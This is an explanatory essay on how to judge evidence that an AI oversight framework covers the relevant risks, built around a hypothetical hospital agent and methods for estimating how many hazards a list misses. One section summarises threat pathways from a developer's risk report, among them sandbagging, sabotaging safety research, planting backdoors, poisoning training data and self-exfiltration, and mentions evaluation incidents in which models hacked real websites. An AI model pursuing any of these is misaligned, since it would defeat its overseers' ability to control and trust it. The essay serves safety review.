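# Judging the evidence behind coverage claims in AI oversight frameworks

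## What coverage means and what is offered as proof of it

An oversight framework is a set of rules, roles and checks that an organisation adopts to keep the risks of AI systems within stated limits. Companies that develop AI models write such frameworks, as do standards bodies, governments, and the banks and hospitals that use the models.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is a general-purpose framework that any organisation may adopt. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A frontier safety framework is narrower, because it is a company's own protocol for its most capable models. The company identifies a few ways in which a model could contribute to severe harm, sets a capability threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once tests indicate that a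 model is near the threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

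People who write or adopt AI oversight frameworks tend to say that theirs covers the relevant risks. A coverage claim is a claim that a framework deals with all, or a stated share, of the hazards in its scope, where a hazard is a way the overseen system could lead to harm. Such claims are hard to judge mainly because "deals with" can mean anything from naming a hazard in a list to providing a safeguard that has been shown to stop accidents.

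### A hospital group and its framework

Suppose a hospital group lets AI agents work in its patient records. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a real one, Hyperscribe, which listens to a consultation and turns it into structured commands, such as adding a condition to the patient's problem list or creating a medication order.

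The invented group's agents can also change records and place orders. The group has written a framework for overseeing them and says that it covers the relevant risks. As evidence, the group offers six scenarios it wrote itself, a red-team study in which 520 prompts produced no harmful output, and a written safety case. A reviewer has to decide whether to believe the claim.

### Four levels of coverage

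An agent placing a drug order in the wrong patient's record is one hazard that can illustrate what the claim could mean. It is a plausible hazard. Shah and colleagues list the kinds of problem their engineers investigate, and their example of one that needs extended research is one patient's data contaminating another's, with the root cause unclear.

| Level | What has to be true | The wrong-patient order |
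|---|---|---|
| Named | The hazard is on the framework's list | The list has an entry for orders placed in the wrong record |
| Assigned | The hazard has a control, and someone owns it | A pharmacist must check every agent-placed drug order against the patient's details before release |
| Operating | Records show that the control runs | The log holds a pharmacist's sign-off for nearly every agent-placed order last month |
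| Effective | Tests show that the control works | An auditor slips in wrong-patient orders unannounced, and the pharmacists stop them |

A reviewer can check the first two levels by reading the framework. Checking the third requires records from the wards, and checking the fourth requires an experiment or something close to one. A framework can fully meet the first three levels and still fail the fourth, because a pharmacist who approves orders without reading them produces the same log as one who reads them first.

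A true coverage claim can mislead when a reader takes it at a higher level than the writer meant. The hospital's framework says "we cover wrong-patient orders", meaning that these orders are on its list and the pharmacist is responsible for checking for them. The board takes this to mean that wrong-patient orders will not get through.

Readers can make the same mistake with careful publications. METR includes a table of the threat models that each company's policy covers. Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks; Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). The table uses "covered" to mean that the policy includes the threat, which is a fair use of the word. A reader who concludes that Google DeepMind's models are safer against manipulation than Meta's has gone from the first level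 to the fourth.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) compares published frameworks by which of seven domains each one addresses, from organisational structure to monitoring. It calls one tool, OPTICA, the most comprehensive of the set because it treats every stage of an AI system's life in detail. "Most comprehensive" here describes the topics the tool covers, but someone could easily quote the phrase in a board paper as though it described how much protection the tool provides.

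Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, draw similar distinctions for the NIST framework. They separate governance activity (policies, committees, dashboards) from governance value, which is activity that improves what the organisation can see, decide or correct, and they separate both from risk reduction. They then had a language model play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, in three awkward cases for each of two AI systems. This produced 120 responses, which a language model also scored. The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework's language into tasks for themselves. Whether those tasks added governance value depended heavily on the role, since some roles had no route to anyone with the authority to change things. Plausible risk reduction was rarer still. It appeared only where there was governance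 value and the framework fully fitted the system as people used it, and not always then.

Simulated employees are weak evidence about real ones, and Simons and Broniatowski do not offer the exercise as a prediction of how real staff would behave. It is more useful for showing where a framework can fail. The NIST framework fitted a self-contained credit-risk model better than it fitted an AI assistant built into the underwriters' daily work. That result is still relevant to the hospital, because an agent that writes into live records is much more like the assistant.

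### What the usual evidence observes

A scenario walkthrough takes a described case through the framework step by step to show what the framework would do. It examines only the text. It can establish that the rules have an answer for this case and that the steps fit together, and it sometimes exposes a gap, such as a night shift on which nobody has the authority to switch the agent off. Readers must still infer that staff would follow the steps, that the steps would work, and that other cases would go as well. The last inference is weak when the framework's authors chose the cases, since they are likely to choose ones their rules can answer.

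In a red-team study, people or programs try to make a system fail. The study shows how one version of the agent responded to a particular set of prompts. The reviewer still has to infer that the prompts resemble what the agent will receive on the wards, that whoever scored the outputs would have recognised a harmful one, and that failures too rare to appear in 520 tries are rare enough to accept. In addition, the hospital's study tested the agent, while the coverage claim is about the framework. If the agent behaves well throughout the test, the pharmacist has nothing to catch, so the test doesn't show whether the pharmacist would catch a failure.

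A safety case is a written argument, built up step by step from evidence, for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It adds no observations of its own, but it lays out the reasoning so that a reviewer can challenge each step. A specific doubt that would undermine a step if it were true is called a defeater. If the hospital's safety case rests on the six scenarios and the 520 prompts, it consists of two observations and an argument about them, and it would be a mistake to count these as three independent pieces of evidence.

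The likelihood ratio is one way to measure how much this evidence should change a reviewer's judgement. It is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. A ratio near one means the result is about equally likely whether the system is unsafe or acceptable, so it carries almost no information. The further the ratio falls below one, the more the result counts in the system's favour.

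Suppose the hospital audits its pharmacist check by asking the pharmacists to describe the procedure. They pass 95 times in 100 if the check is sound and 90 times in 100 if it is unsound, because people can describe a step that they skip. The ratio is 90 divided by 95, or about 0.95, so a pass should lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that the check is unsound from 50% to only 49%. Now suppose the auditor instead slips in ten wrong-patient orders and counts it as a pass if the pharmacists stop at least nine. A sound check passes 80 times in 100 and an unsound one 4 times in 100. The ratio is 0.05, so a pass should lower the same estimate from 50% to about 5%, though the hospital would record both audits as "passed".

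### How often anyone has tested a framework

Frameworks like the hospital's have no record of working. If they had one, the hospital could reasonably cite it and argue that nobody runs experiments on every rule.

Shah and colleagues write that working implementations of governance for clinical AI "remain rare", and cite the review by Hussein and colleagues, which covers frameworks published from 2019 to 2024. (Its abstract gives the number of frameworks as 35, and its results section gives 29 articles.) Hussein and colleagues report limited evidence that any of these frameworks is effective, and they recommend randomised trials of the frameworks themselves. Most of the documents were so conceptual that the standard tools for judging bias in clinical studies did not apply. One framework in the review, Duke University Health System's, was clearly in use and governed 52 models when its developers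 published it. It therefore showed coverage at the operating level, which most of the others could not.

*Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a scoping review of frameworks for acute care with searches up to March 2025, identified 77 frameworks. Nobody had evaluated any of them for effectiveness in making AI safe or responsible. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as an AI governance committee. Many may therefore not reach even the assigned level.

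Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched up to March 2026 with stricter criteria and kept 19 frameworks. Of these, 18 call for validating or evaluating the AI. Only 6 came from primary studies, and 17 scored three or less out of seven for implementability. The score rates the information a document gives about feasibility, barriers and resources, so a low score indicates thin reporting and does not establish that the framework failed in use. Duke's framework, with its 52 models, scored two.

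*The real-world impact of artificial intelligence ethics frameworks* (2025) looked for studies of ethics frameworks that healthcare organisations had put into practice. Of 1,807 records, 16 studies qualified. They reported better processes, including more trust in AI and closer compliance with ethical standards, but none demonstrated a direct link to an outcome such as patient safety. These healthcare reviews overlap (Duke's framework is in at least two of them), so a reviewer should not add their totals together.

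Validation appears slightly more common outside medicine. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 responsible AI tools, such as checklists, questionnaires and software used to put frameworks into practice. For 82 of them (36.3%), they found some mention that the creators had checked usability or effectiveness. But they counted a hypothetical case study as a check, so the hospital group's six scenarios would also qualify. Even fewer of the tools may have been tested for effectiveness, since *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that evaluators had concentrated on whether people could use the tools and had neglected whether the tools changed anything.

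A similar gap exists after an accident. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), an analysis of 480 publicly reported AI incidents, starts from the observation that it remains unclear whether the duties meant to manage AI risks take effect in practice. It also distinguishes an organisation with no record of having run a control from one that a court or regulator has found in breach, two cases that reviewers often confuse. A missing log leaves coverage unproven at the operating level, but it does not prove that the control never ran.

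*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reaches a much harsher verdict. It synthesises 130 studies and concludes that traditional oversight fails, showing "high procedural maturity but alarming scientific immaturity". Its method is not good enough to rely on. The text reports 4,286 records from five databases, but the table of searches in those databases adds up to 589. The table gives 518 as the number of unique records, while the text gives it as the number left after reviewers had screened 2,914. The text also explains the exclusion of 388 reports at the last stage in two ways, once by type (purely normative papers, untested blueprints, vendor whitepapers, legal commentaries) and once by low quality scores, and each explanation accounts for all 388. Both can be right only if the reports excluded by type were exactly the ones that scored badly.

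Even with clean counts, the synthesis could not show what share of frameworks is untested, because Amin and colleagues removed 118 conceptual blueprints for lacking empirical validation. Dividing 118 by 518 gives 23%, but that figure would describe only one search, built around phrases like "pacing problem" and "ex-ante", and it would rely on an exclusion list with two explanations that look incompatible.

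The healthcare reviews are therefore the better guide, though they support only a limited conclusion. None of the 77 frameworks written for settings like the hospital group's had been evaluated for effectiveness, so the group cannot cite the track record of similar frameworks. Its claim has to rest on the six scenarios, the 520 prompts and the safety case. The lack of evaluation is not evidence that the frameworks fail, since many are young and hospitals may test theirs without publishing the results.

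## Stating the claim and checking the list of hazards

No event could prove the hospital group's claim wrong as it is currently worded. If an agent harms a patient in a way the framework never mentions, the group can say that this was not one of the relevant risks. If the framework does mention it, the group can say that the hazard was covered, because it was on the list and had an owner. A reviewer can't judge whether the six scenarios and the 520 prompts support the claim until the claim is definite, so the review has to begin with the wording.

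### Rewriting the claim

The group has to fix six things before its claim can turn out false.

| What to fix | How loose wording protects the claim | The hospital group's choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | The vendor updates the model, and the evidence describes the old one | Version 3.2 of the agent, with permission to change records and place orders |
| Setting and users | Evidence from a quiet clinic stands in for a busy ward | Doctors and nurses on the adult wards |
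| Severity | The authors drop a hazard by calling it minor | Harm that needs treatment or a longer stay, or anything worse |
| Period | The claim outlives the conditions it described | 1 January to 30 June 2027, ending early if the vendor changes the model |
| Level of coverage | "Covers" slides from named to effective | Operating |
| Hazard list | Nobody can tell what the framework covers all of | The 24 hazards on the list dated 1 December 2026 |

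The hazard list needs the most care, because it is the denominator of any coverage percentage and the people who report the percentage usually write the list. Suppose that 18 of the 24 hazards had controls that run, which is 75%. Deleting the other six would raise coverage to 100% without any change on the wards. Splitting one well-controlled hazard, such as wrong-dose orders, into five entries for five classes of drug would raise coverage from 75% to 79% (22 out of 28).

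A reviewer should therefore ask for two claims in place of one. The control claim is about the hazards on the list:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, when doctors and nurses on the adult wards use version 3.2 of the agent, each of the 24 hazards on the list of 1 December 2026 has a control, and records show that the control runs.

The list claim is about the list itself:

> The list contains at least 90% of the hazards through which this use of the agent could cause harm that needs treatment or a longer stay, or anything worse.

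Evidence could now refute either claim. A month of missing pharmacist sign-offs would refute the control claim. Finding three serious hazards that are not on the list would refute the list claim, because the list would then cover only 24 of 27, which is less than 90%.

The group may reasonably object that nobody can know what share of the hazards it has found. If so, it should withdraw the list claim and tell the board that it vouches only for the 24 hazards it thought of, which is a much weaker claim than "we cover the relevant risks".

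### Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the list claim openly. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings is mostly an argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modelling means working out in advance how harm could come about.

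The section is specific about much of what the hospital group left vague. It focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July 2026, and it counts only catastrophic harm. Anthropic divides that risk into three parts: harm from unintended misalignment through eight listed pathways, harm from unintended misalignment through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. Most of the section deals with the eight pathways. Anthropic argues in Claim 7 that the unlisted pathways add little risk, and in Claim 8 that deliberate engineering adds little.

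In two of the eight pathways, a model could undermine safety research, either by holding back effort generally or by sabotaging particular projects. A model could also plant backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself out of the company and run elsewhere, or keep running inside the company without permission. In the last two pathways, it could undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers or decisions in major governments.

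Claim 7 takes up about two pages of a 186-page report. In it, Anthropic argues that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways, and that for each one there is good reason to expect either that it won't happen or that Anthropic would catch and limit it.

Anthropic's staff would probably still report that they could not think of any more pathways if there were a ninth that none of them had thought of. The likelihood ratio for that report is therefore close to one, unless the search was good enough that it would probably have turned up a ninth. A reader who wants to rely on Claim 7 needs to know who took part in the search, how long they spent, and whether anyone drew up a list without seeing Anthropic's.

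The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects Claim 7 on related grounds. He thinks the list is useful and necessary, but he denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out all others. He compares the list to a held-out test set, the data that researchers exclude from a model's training so they can measure how it performs on new cases. If Anthropic had designed its safeguards without considering these eight pathways, their success on all eight would be some evidence about a ninth. But Anthropic designed them with the eight in mind, so their success is little evidence about pathways that aren't on the list.

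I expect Anthropic's best reply to be that some safeguards are general. Its monitors also look for severe violations of what the user wanted and for attempts to hide activity, whichever pathway these might serve. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist who reads every order may stop an error that nobody listed. A general control may therefore stop an unlisted hazard, but a developer can hardly take credit for this until somebody has tested the control on hazards it was not built for.

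Some hazards are missing from the eight pathways because Anthropic excluded them by definition. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic states that its threat model leaves out "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. As thezvi points out, the August section also excludes sloppy code, and it assesses present models and covers future ones only to the extent that today's misalignment could affect them. He also finds it odd that cyber risks are not among the full report's core threat models, which are misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

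These exclusions are legitimate as long as readers keep them in mind, but incidents outside a threat model can still change a developer's estimate of the risk inside it. Anthropic raised its overall rating for this section from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, an evaluation had given models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. None of this was a catastrophe, so it does not refute Claim 7 as stated.

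Reviewers should also ask how the list has changed over time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine "representative" pathways in Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists eight and has a separate section on other pathways. Anthropic may have merged two entries, ruled one out or stopped worrying about it. The hospital group should record every hazard it removes from its own list, and the reason, so that reviewers don't have to guess.

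### How readers miss what a list leaves out

Classic experiments suggest that a reviewer who reads the list attentively may still miss omissions. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a fault tree for a car that fails to start, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes grouped into branches below. The full version had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

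Other participants received a tree with three branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those cases into "all other problems". Lay participants who saw the full tree put 7.8 cases in 100 under that heading and another 39 under the three branches missing from one pruned version. The group with that version should therefore have put about 47 cases in 100 under "all other problems", but they put 14 there.

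Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, though by less than the lay group. With the full tree, they assigned 6 cases in 100 to "all other problems". With three branches missing, they should have assigned about 44, but they assigned 21.5. They accounted for about two fifths of the missing cases, compared with about a sixth for the lay group. Overall, people were "quite insensitive" to what the experimenters had left out.

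Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had little effect on people's judgements. But Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made its causes seem more important. So the hospital could split wrong-dose orders into five entries in good faith and still leave the board thinking that most of the danger comes from dosing.

It is less clear why people miss the gaps. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). Readers may think of them but file them under a branch that is still there, such as putting a bad starter motor under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The first explanation suggests having reviewers write their own list before they see the one under review, the second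 suggests defining the entries more sharply, and the third suggests telling reviewers that the list may be incomplete.

Estimating frequencies for a car is a different task from looking for hazards in a hospital, and people asked to look for gaps may do better than people who only fill in numbers. Still, a board that reads the group's list and finds nothing missing has added very little evidence that the list is complete. An "other risks" entry at the bottom does not help much either, since the car diagram always included "all other problems".

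### What happens when separate teams make their own lists

If reading a list of hazards is a poor way to check it, a second group can make its own list for comparison. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, had two groups of staff from the same English hospital trust analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups followed the same method with the same facilitator. Fewer than one in five of the failures they identified appeared on both lists.

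The evidence from chemical plants is more mixed. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams that each analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Teams that ranked hazards by probability largely agreed with one another on the ranking, but could reach completely different conclusions from teams that ranked hazards by their worst consequences. The teams' estimates of how often a given accident would happen, and of its consequences, also differed widely.

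Competent people with the same information evidently produce different lists, which is the reason for a hospital to have two teams. The hospital should not take disagreement as a sign that one team did badly. The amount of disagreement gives some indication of how much both teams have missed.

Teams often build a list of hazards by starting from a published taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, is a public database of more than a thousand risks taken from existing frameworks and sorted into seven domains, including misinformation, privacy and security, and human-computer interaction. A team that works through it will consider harms that are easy to forget on a ward, such as the agent transcribing some accents less accurately than others, or junior doctors losing the habit of checking doses themselves.

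A taxonomy's weakness is that its entries are general. Almost everything that worries the hospital's pharmacists would fit under the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. The group could list one hazard in each of the seven domains and truthfully report that it had covered all seven, even if the list left out wrong-patient orders.

The other approach derives hazards from how people and machines control one another in the particular system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed for complex engineered systems, does this in four steps. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. Third, they ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out what could cause each unsafe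 instruction.

In the hospital, a doctor instructs the agent, the agent places an order, a pharmacist releases it and a nurse gives the drug. STPA uses four prompts for the unsafe versions of an instruction, and for "place a drug order" they might produce these hazards:

| Prompt | Hazard |
|---|---|
| The instruction is missing when needed | The agent leaves out a drug that the doctor dictated |
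| The instruction is itself unsafe | The agent orders the drug in the wrong patient's record |
| The timing or sequence is wrong | The agent places the order before it records the allergy the patient has just mentioned |
| The instruction stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent leaves a seven-day course running after the doctor has ended it |

The search for causes may then reveal something that no general taxonomy would contain. Suppose the pharmacist's screen shows the agent's summary of the consultation. If the agent attached the consultation to the wrong patient, the order and the summary will match, and the pharmacist will not notice the error. The control on the framework's list would then fail in exactly the case it was meant to catch.

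STPA can also miss hazards, because it traces them only to losses that the analysts named at the start and only through parts of the system that they drew. If they left the vendor who receives the recordings out of the diagram, the analysis will not identify the risk of a leak there. A reviewer should want both kinds of list, and should look first at hazards that appear on only one.

### Estimating what both lists missed

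Suppose the hospital group lists 24 hazards and an independent team lists 20, with 12 appearing on both lists. Together they list 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different hazards. The hospital group's 24 are 75% of these, and any hazards both teams missed would lower that share, so the claim that its list covers "at least 90%" of hazards is false.

The group can merge the two lists and make the claim again for all 32 hazards. To judge this new claim, the reviewer needs an estimate of how many hazards neither team found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark.

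Call the unknown total N. The authors found 24 of the N hazards, so their share is 24/N. Now assume that the independent team was no more likely to find a hazard that the authors had found than one they had missed. The team's 20 hazards are then a fair sample for checking the authors' list. The authors had 12 of those 20, or 60%, so the reviewer estimates that they had 60% of all the hazards:

24/N = 12/20, so N = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

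About 40 hazards exist. The two teams' merged list contains 32 of them, or about 80%, which is still short of 90%.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The formula corrected for small samples gives 39 hazards in total, with a 95% range of very roughly 30 to 48. Since 32 are already known, between 0 and about 16 could be missing. The reviewer can tell the group that it has not shown 90% coverage, though the true figure could still be 90% or higher.

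The assumption of independence causes more trouble than the small numbers. Suppose both teams began by reading the same taxonomy, that 55 hazards really exist, and that only 15 of them are in it. Each team picks up 12 of those 15 by reading. The other 40 are much harder to find, and the authors find 12 of them and the independent team 8. If within each group of hazards the teams' finds are independent, this is what to expect:

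| | Hazards that exist | Authors find | Team finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the taxonomy | 15 | 12 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Not in the taxonomy | 40 | 12 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Total | 55 | 24 | 20 | 12 |

The totals are still 24, 20 and 12, so the formula again gives 40 hazards with 8 missing, but the true figures are 55 and 23. Most of the overlap comes from the teams' shared reading, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many hazards are missing. Even without any taxonomy, the estimate is too low when some hazards are more obvious than others, which is nearly always the case. The reviewer should therefore treat 8 as more likely too low than too high.

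A team that has seen the original list of hazards cannot produce an independent second list. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticise Anthropic's list but not provide an independent one.

The estimate can also be too high. If the authors use a taxonomy and the other team uses STPA, each may find hazards that the other's method tends to miss. The overlap then shrinks for reasons unrelated to how many hazards remain. If it fell from 12 to 6, the formula would give 80 hazards. Using different methods is a good way to find hazards, but it makes the estimate harder to interpret. A group that has the resources should have two teams each use both methods, without talking to each other.

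Somebody must also decide when two entries describe the same hazard, such as whether "order placed in the wrong record" is the same as "one patient's data contaminates another's". Using the same two lists, a strict reader who matches only 8 pairs estimates a total of 60 hazards, with 24 missing from both lists, while a lenient reader who matches 15 pairs estimates a total of 32, with 3 missing.

A sensible rule is to count two entries as one hazard if the same control would stop both. A pharmacist comparing an order with the patient's details could catch an order entered in the wrong record but might not catch a note about another patient's allergy, so these are two hazards. The reviewer should write down the rule before matching begins and assign the matching to someone who doesn't know what answer the group hopes for.

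The same limits apply when researchers use the method on other subjects. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how many useful fragments of a prompt (the text that instructs a language model) their search had not yet found. They drew fragments from the web, a language model's suggestions and the output of an existing tool for improving prompts, and treated two fragments as the same if their wording overlapped enough. Their formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, uses the number of items seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice, so it works for more than two lists. They warn that it gives a minimum and covers only what their chosen sources could have produced. The second limit applies to a hospital too, because the estimate cannot account for hazards that neither team could have thought of.

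### Estimating from repeated findings

Capture-recapture treats a hazard that turns up every day the same as one that turns up once in ten years. Another method, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates how often something new will turn up. It needs a collection of findings rather than two lists. The hospital's 520 prompts can't be used for this because they produced no harmful output to sort. Suppose that during a trial on the wards, staff file 200 reports of the agent doing something wrong, and the reviewer sorts them into types. Thirty types appear only once.

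The Good-Turing estimate is the share of findings whose type appeared exactly once. Here it is 30/200, so the next report has about a 15% chance of being of a type nobody has seen yet.

If a reviewer takes out each of the 200 reports in turn and checks whether its type appears among the other 199, exactly 30 will have no match, because 30 reports are the only ones of their type. The next report is in much the same position as each report taken out, so the chance that its type is new should be about 30 in 200, or 15%.

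Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why language models invent facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, many other birthdays probably do not appear at all, and the model has no pattern to infer them from. They expect a model to get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong just after its initial training.

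They also give a bound on the estimate's error. For N independent findings, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true chance that the next finding will be new. For 200 findings and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 0.005 + 0.358, or about 36 percentage points. The hospital's 15% could thus be anything from 0 to 51%. The bound holds however common or rare the various types are, so the actual error will usually be much smaller. But to guarantee an error of at most 5 points, the group would need more than 10,000 reports.

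Even that guarantee depends on the reports being independent draws from the situation in the claim. Reports from a single ward, or several about the same faulty template, do not meet this condition. Staff also report only what they notice, so an error that looks like an ordinary order will be missing however many reports are collected. And 15% is a share of reports, which doesn't account for how much harm each error causes. An error that happens once in 100,000 orders hardly affects the estimate, even though it may kill someone.

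The grouping of the reports matters at least as much as their number. The same 200 reports can give almost any answer:

| How the reviewer groups the reports | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|
| By the part of the record affected | 1 | 0.5% |
| By the control that should have stopped the error | 30 | 15% |
| By control, drug and ward | 110 | 55% |
| Each report as its own type | 200 | 100% |

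A group can make its coverage look more thorough by choosing broad types, and a critic can make it look less thorough by choosing narrow ones, even if both count correctly. Grouping by control is the most useful choice for a reviewer of coverage, because a report of a new type then points to an error that may need a control the framework lacks. It also fits the rule for matching entries on the two hazard lists. With this grouping, the 15% estimates how often such an error will occur on the wards, while the 8 missing hazards estimate how many serious ones the framework still omits. Because these are different quantities, the reviewer should record both figures and not average them.

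## Judging a scenario walkthrough

After checking the hazard list, the reviewer can turn to the hospital group's six scenarios, which all end well. In the third, which is typical, a doctor dictates an antibiotic for one patient while the agent still has another patient's record open, and the agent places the order in that record. A pharmacist receives the order, opens the patient's details, notices that this patient has no infection, rejects the order and files a report. The group's AI safety lead reads the report and suspends the agent on that ward before it places another order.

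The rules therefore specify what to do in this case, and the pharmacist can send a report to someone with the power to stop the agent.

A careful reader may also notice that nobody in the third scenario tells the doctor that the order went astray, so the patient who needed the antibiotic never gets it. The group counted the scenario as a success because the story ends when the agent stops. One scenario can prove that such a gap exists, but successful scenarios can't rule out gaps or show how often the framework would work.

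Researchers who design information systems also have to show that a new design works. Widely used guidelines for their field, published in 2004, list five groups of evaluation methods: observation in real use, analysis, experiments, testing and description. Scenarios belong to the descriptive group. The guidelines don't rank the other four groups, but they reserve description for especially innovative designs that researchers may have no other feasible way to evaluate. Some oversight frameworks are in that position before launch. The hospital group already has agents on its wards, so the reviewer can fairly ask why the group relied on a scenario rather than one of the other methods.

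### When the author writes the problem and the answer

The same people wrote the third scenario and the rules that resolve it. They knew that a pharmacist checks drug orders, so they thought of an error that a pharmacist could catch. An error in a patient's allergy list, which no pharmacist reviews, would have made a worse story. They may have left it out unintentionally because they found it hard to write a scenario without knowing how it would end.

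Agarwal and Nene (2025) are open about how they chose the cases in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, which makes their paper a fair example. Their framework sorts AI governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. They apply it to AI fairness and AI incident reporting, which they "deliberately selected" as a well-developed field and an undeveloped one. They describe the two case studies as validating the framework.

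The case studies show that a policymaker could use the five layers to sort existing efforts and see what is missing. For fairness, Agarwal and Nene find laws or principles, standards, procedures and tools, but little independent certification. For incident reporting, they find gaps in every layer. For instance, the two main public databases of AI incidents use different definitions, which makes their entries hard to compare, and nobody certifies that an organisation reports its incidents properly.

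Neither case study could easily have counted against the framework. Agarwal and Nene credited it with mapping current practice when a layer had something in it, and with revealing a gap when a layer was empty. They also knew much of the incident reporting result in advance. They chose that topic because most countries lack legal mandates, standard categories, systematic procedures and certification for it, and they then reported these same gaps. In the fairness study, one of the Indian metrics they list, the Fairness Score, comes from Agarwal's own earlier work.

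In a simple test that the framework could have failed, several officials would independently sort the same thirty laws, standards and tools into the five layers. If they disagreed about where items belonged, the layers would be less useful than they look. They might disagree, because Agarwal and Nene themselves list one Indian fairness standard under both standards and assessment procedures.

Choosing two contrasting cases was still better than choosing two easy ones. But the word "validation" could lead readers to think that the framework improves fairness or incident reporting, which neither case study measured.

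### Why detail makes a story convincing

The third scenario would be less persuasive if it read only "a pharmacist would stop the order". The open record, the missing infection and the prompt report make the events easy to picture, but each added detail makes the whole story less probable because one more thing has to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, measured how far people get this wrong. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probability of various events in the following year. Half the students considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake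 and flood together.

Professional experience did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as much. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a forum essay, points out that misreading can't explain this, because each group saw only one version and had no reason to take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

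The same error would favour the hospital group. Seven things have to go right in the third scenario: the order reaches the pharmacist, who opens the details, notices the mismatch, rejects the order and files a report, which the safety lead then reads and acts on in time. The scenario seems plausible because each step is likely, but if each has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, all seven will happen only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

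Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probability by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. They still think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, which fairly describes what the group's six stories do.

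People make the error much less often when they think about counts, so the reviewer could ask the group to imagine 100 wrong-patient orders and write down how many would remain after each step of the story. The figures would be guesses, but the group would at least see the number fall from step to step.

### When everyone in the story follows the rules

A scenario walkthrough usually describes what the rules require and then treats it as what would happen. In the third scenario, for example, the pharmacist opens the patient's details because the author needs her to. She is never busy or new to the ward, and she never assumes that the agent is right.

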